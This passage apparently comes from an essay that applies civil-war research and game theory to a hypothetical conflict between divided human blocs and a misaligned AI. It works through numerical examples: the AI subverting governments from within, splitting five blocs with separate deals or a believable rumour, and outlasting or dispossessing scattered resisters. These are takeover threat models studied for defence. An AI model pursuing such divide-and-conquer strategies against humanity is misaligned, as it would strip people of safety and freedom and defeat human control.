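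But Krause's challengers could usually withstand failure. In the earlier example, waiting was worth 17 to a challenger with a 30 per cent chance of taking the lead, and a deal only 10, because the challenger lost nothing by failing. Suppose instead that failure, which was as likely as victory, leaves every group 100 worse off. Waiting is then worth 17 minus 50, or −33, so the challenger accepts the deal. It has a reason to wreck the deal only if it thinks the chance of a later victory is above about 82 per cent.

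Whether this effect carries over therefore depends on whether challengers believe that failure would ruin them too. Findley and colleagues point out that a result that holds in the case where it seems least likely should hold in many others. The Warsaw Ghetto is close to a least likely case for disunity, because its parties faced death together but were not sure of it until most of the community was gone.

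Krause's evidence on the benefits of one dominant group is harder to apply. The FLN became dominant by destroying its rivals, and a nuclear power that tried this could cause the catastrophe it hoped to prevent.

A stalemate is also a failure for rebels, who have to change something to succeed. It would be a good result for humans, who start with most of the power and only need to keep it, provided the AI did not use the time to grow stronger.

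### Resistance to outright defeat

Governments defeated fewer than one in five of the rebel groups whose endings are known, and groups with rivals did not lose more often than others. Weak groups can survive for years because the government needs the people they hide among or tires of paying to hunt them, as France did in Algeria.

Suppose guerrillas in one province do damage worth 5 a year. Destroying them would cost the government 60 in fighting and ruin a province that would otherwise pay 200 in taxes over the coming decades. A government that looks ten years ahead would save 50 in damage by destroying them, while one that looks thirty years ahead would save 150.

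| | Looks ten years ahead (saves 50) | Looks thirty years ahead (saves 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the province (cost 260) | Leaves them alone | Leaves them alone |
| Does not need the province (cost 60) | Leaves them alone | Destroys them |

The guerrillas are safe if the government needs the province or is impatient. An AI that ran its own factories and power stations would not need the province. It would have no voters or conscripts to tire of the war, and it might plan much further ahead than any government. Such an AI belongs in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, where neither condition holds. An AI that still depended on human labour would be in the top row, where scattering would help people as it helps guerrillas.

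An AI might also ignore people who did it no harm. If the guerrillas' damage fell to 1 a year, even an adversary that looked thirty years ahead would prevent only 30 in damage by destroying them, so it would leave them alone. But these people would survive because they had stopped being a threat, so they could not hope to win. The AI might still take the land and energy they lived on.

The customs that limit human wars might not protect a divided humanity in a war with an AI. Goldstein draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies keep wars limited by recognising obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the ban on nuclear weapons. Both sides benefit when both observe these boundaries. An AI with no cities, civilians or territory of its own would gain less from a rule that protects them.

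Division could also help if the AI tried to take over governments from within. If it had a 50 per cent chance of subverting any one government, including a single world government, it would have only about a 3 per cent chance of subverting all of five independent ones. This advantage shrinks if the governments rely on the same software or AI advisers, because one weakness could then let the AI subvert all five.

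### Five blocs and one offer

Suppose humanity consists of five blocs and a misaligned AI offers each a separate deal. Each bloc cares only about being safe at the end. If all five resist together, they succeed with probability 0.7, and each bloc that leaves lowers this by 0.15 for those that remain. The AI honours a separate deal with probability 0.5, whatever happens.

| Other blocs that leave | Chance of safety if this bloc resists | Chance of safety if it takes the deal |
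|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A bloc does better to resist if at most one other takes the deal, and better to take the deal if two or more others do. So no bloc gains by switching alone, whether all five are resisting or all five are taking the deal. Everyone is safer if all five resist, but the blocs could all take the deal just because each expects the others to. If a bloc thinks the other four are each equally likely to take the deal, it should take it too once it puts that chance above one in three. The AI might therefore only need to spread a believable rumour.

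Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate but can each catch a hare alone. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) uses the stag hunt as one of two settings for classifying the ways an opponent can split a group.

The answer changes with the chance that the AI honours a deal.

| Chance that the AI honours a deal | When resisting is better |
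|---|---|
| 0.05 | Always, even if all four others leave |
| 0.20 | If at most three others leave |
| 0.30 | If at most two others leave |
| 0.50 | If at most one other leaves |
| 0.60 | Only if no other bloc leaves |
| 0.80 | Never |

The blocs may also disagree about this chance. If some leave because they trust the AI, whether the rest follow depends on how much they trust it too. Suppose two blocs put the chance at 0.8 and the other three put it at 0.5. The two leave at once. The other three would have preferred joint resistance, but their chance of success without the two is 0.40, so they leave as well. If the three had trusted the AI less and put the chance at 0.3, they would have kept fighting.

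The example leaves out several things. Real blocs differ in strength, and losing the one with most of the chip factories would matter more than losing another. The AI may grow stronger while the blocs are deciding, and may have less reason to honour any deal once nobody is left to resist it. Being safe under an AI's protection may be worth much less than being safe and free. The blocs in the example choose at the same time, but a real AI could approach them one after another, and in Che and Spier's model sequential offers leave the plaintiffs worse off. The blocs also cannot pay each other to stay, although Che and Spier find that transfer payments can raise the plaintiffs' joint payoff.

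The most important omission may be that a bloc that leaves could benefit if the others win. The example puts its chance of safety at 0.5 even then. If the others' victory made it safe too, leaving alone would give it a safety probability of about 0.78, compared with 0.70 for staying. This is because the others would win with a probability of 0.55, and the AI would honour the deal half the time in the remaining 0.45 of cases. Leaving would then be better whatever the others did, but if all five left, each would have only a 0.5 chance of safety. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and Posner and colleagues use the indefinitely repeated version of that game as their other setting.

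The blocs that keep resisting could change this by threatening not to protect any bloc that makes a deal with the AI, should they win. A bloc with a deal would then be safe only if the AI won and kept its word, so a bloc would do better to resist even after two others had made deals. But the resisting blocs might not carry out the threat after the war, so they have a commitment problem too.

### The case against transferring anything

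A sceptic could argue that civil war research offers nothing reliable here, because its results don't transfer well even from one set of civil wars to another. More factions meant more infighting in movements for self-determination, but Fjelde and Nilsson found that the number of groups had no significant effect on infighting across civil conflicts in general. Sharing a foreign sponsor made alliances more likely across 51 countries, but not among Syria's rebels. If results vary this much between wars among humans, a conflict with an AI seems far too different for them to apply.

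Relying on mechanisms may also give researchers too much freedom. The literature contains enough mechanisms to support almost any prediction, so an author can choose the ones that fit a conclusion he already holds. Findley and colleagues warn about a similar problem, in which scholars see their results and then define a target population that confirms their theory. They add that nobody can verify a claim about the future at the time of the study.

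A hazard ratio from rebel groups cannot be used to estimate how quickly states would sign deals with an AI. Estimates sometimes carry over to new settings in other fields, and Findley and colleagues cite an analysis of many randomised trials that found some evidence of this. But they doubt that the analysis can account for how researchers chose their sites. The trials also took place in settings that already existed, unlike the one considered here.

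A mechanism can carry over to a new setting even if the size of its effect does not. *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation* (Slough and Tyson 2024) puts mechanisms at the centre of what social scientists can learn across places and times. Weak parties had trouble relying on the promises of stronger ones in Afghanistan, Sri Lanka and eighteenth-century Bengal. In Che and Spier's model, an opponent can play parties off against each other without any violence. A mechanism that appears in such different settings probably doesn't depend on anything peculiar to rebels.

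A mechanism general enough to apply everywhere may predict very little. Like Afghan warlords, states facing an AI would probably distrust promises that nobody can enforce, but we can't infer from this how many would sign an agreement anyway.

*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) proposes that researchers state which differences between the old setting and the new one they consider plausible, then check which conclusions hold under all of them. The framework is meant for experiments, but the same procedure works for the five blocs. They are safer if all resist than if all take the deal, as long as the chance that the AI honours a deal is below 0.70. The departure of two blocs brings down the rest only if that chance is above 0.40. Someone who is sure the chance is between 0 and 0.3 should therefore conclude that resisting together is safer and that two departures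 would not bring down the rest. Civil war data cannot supply the chance, because it depends on the AI.
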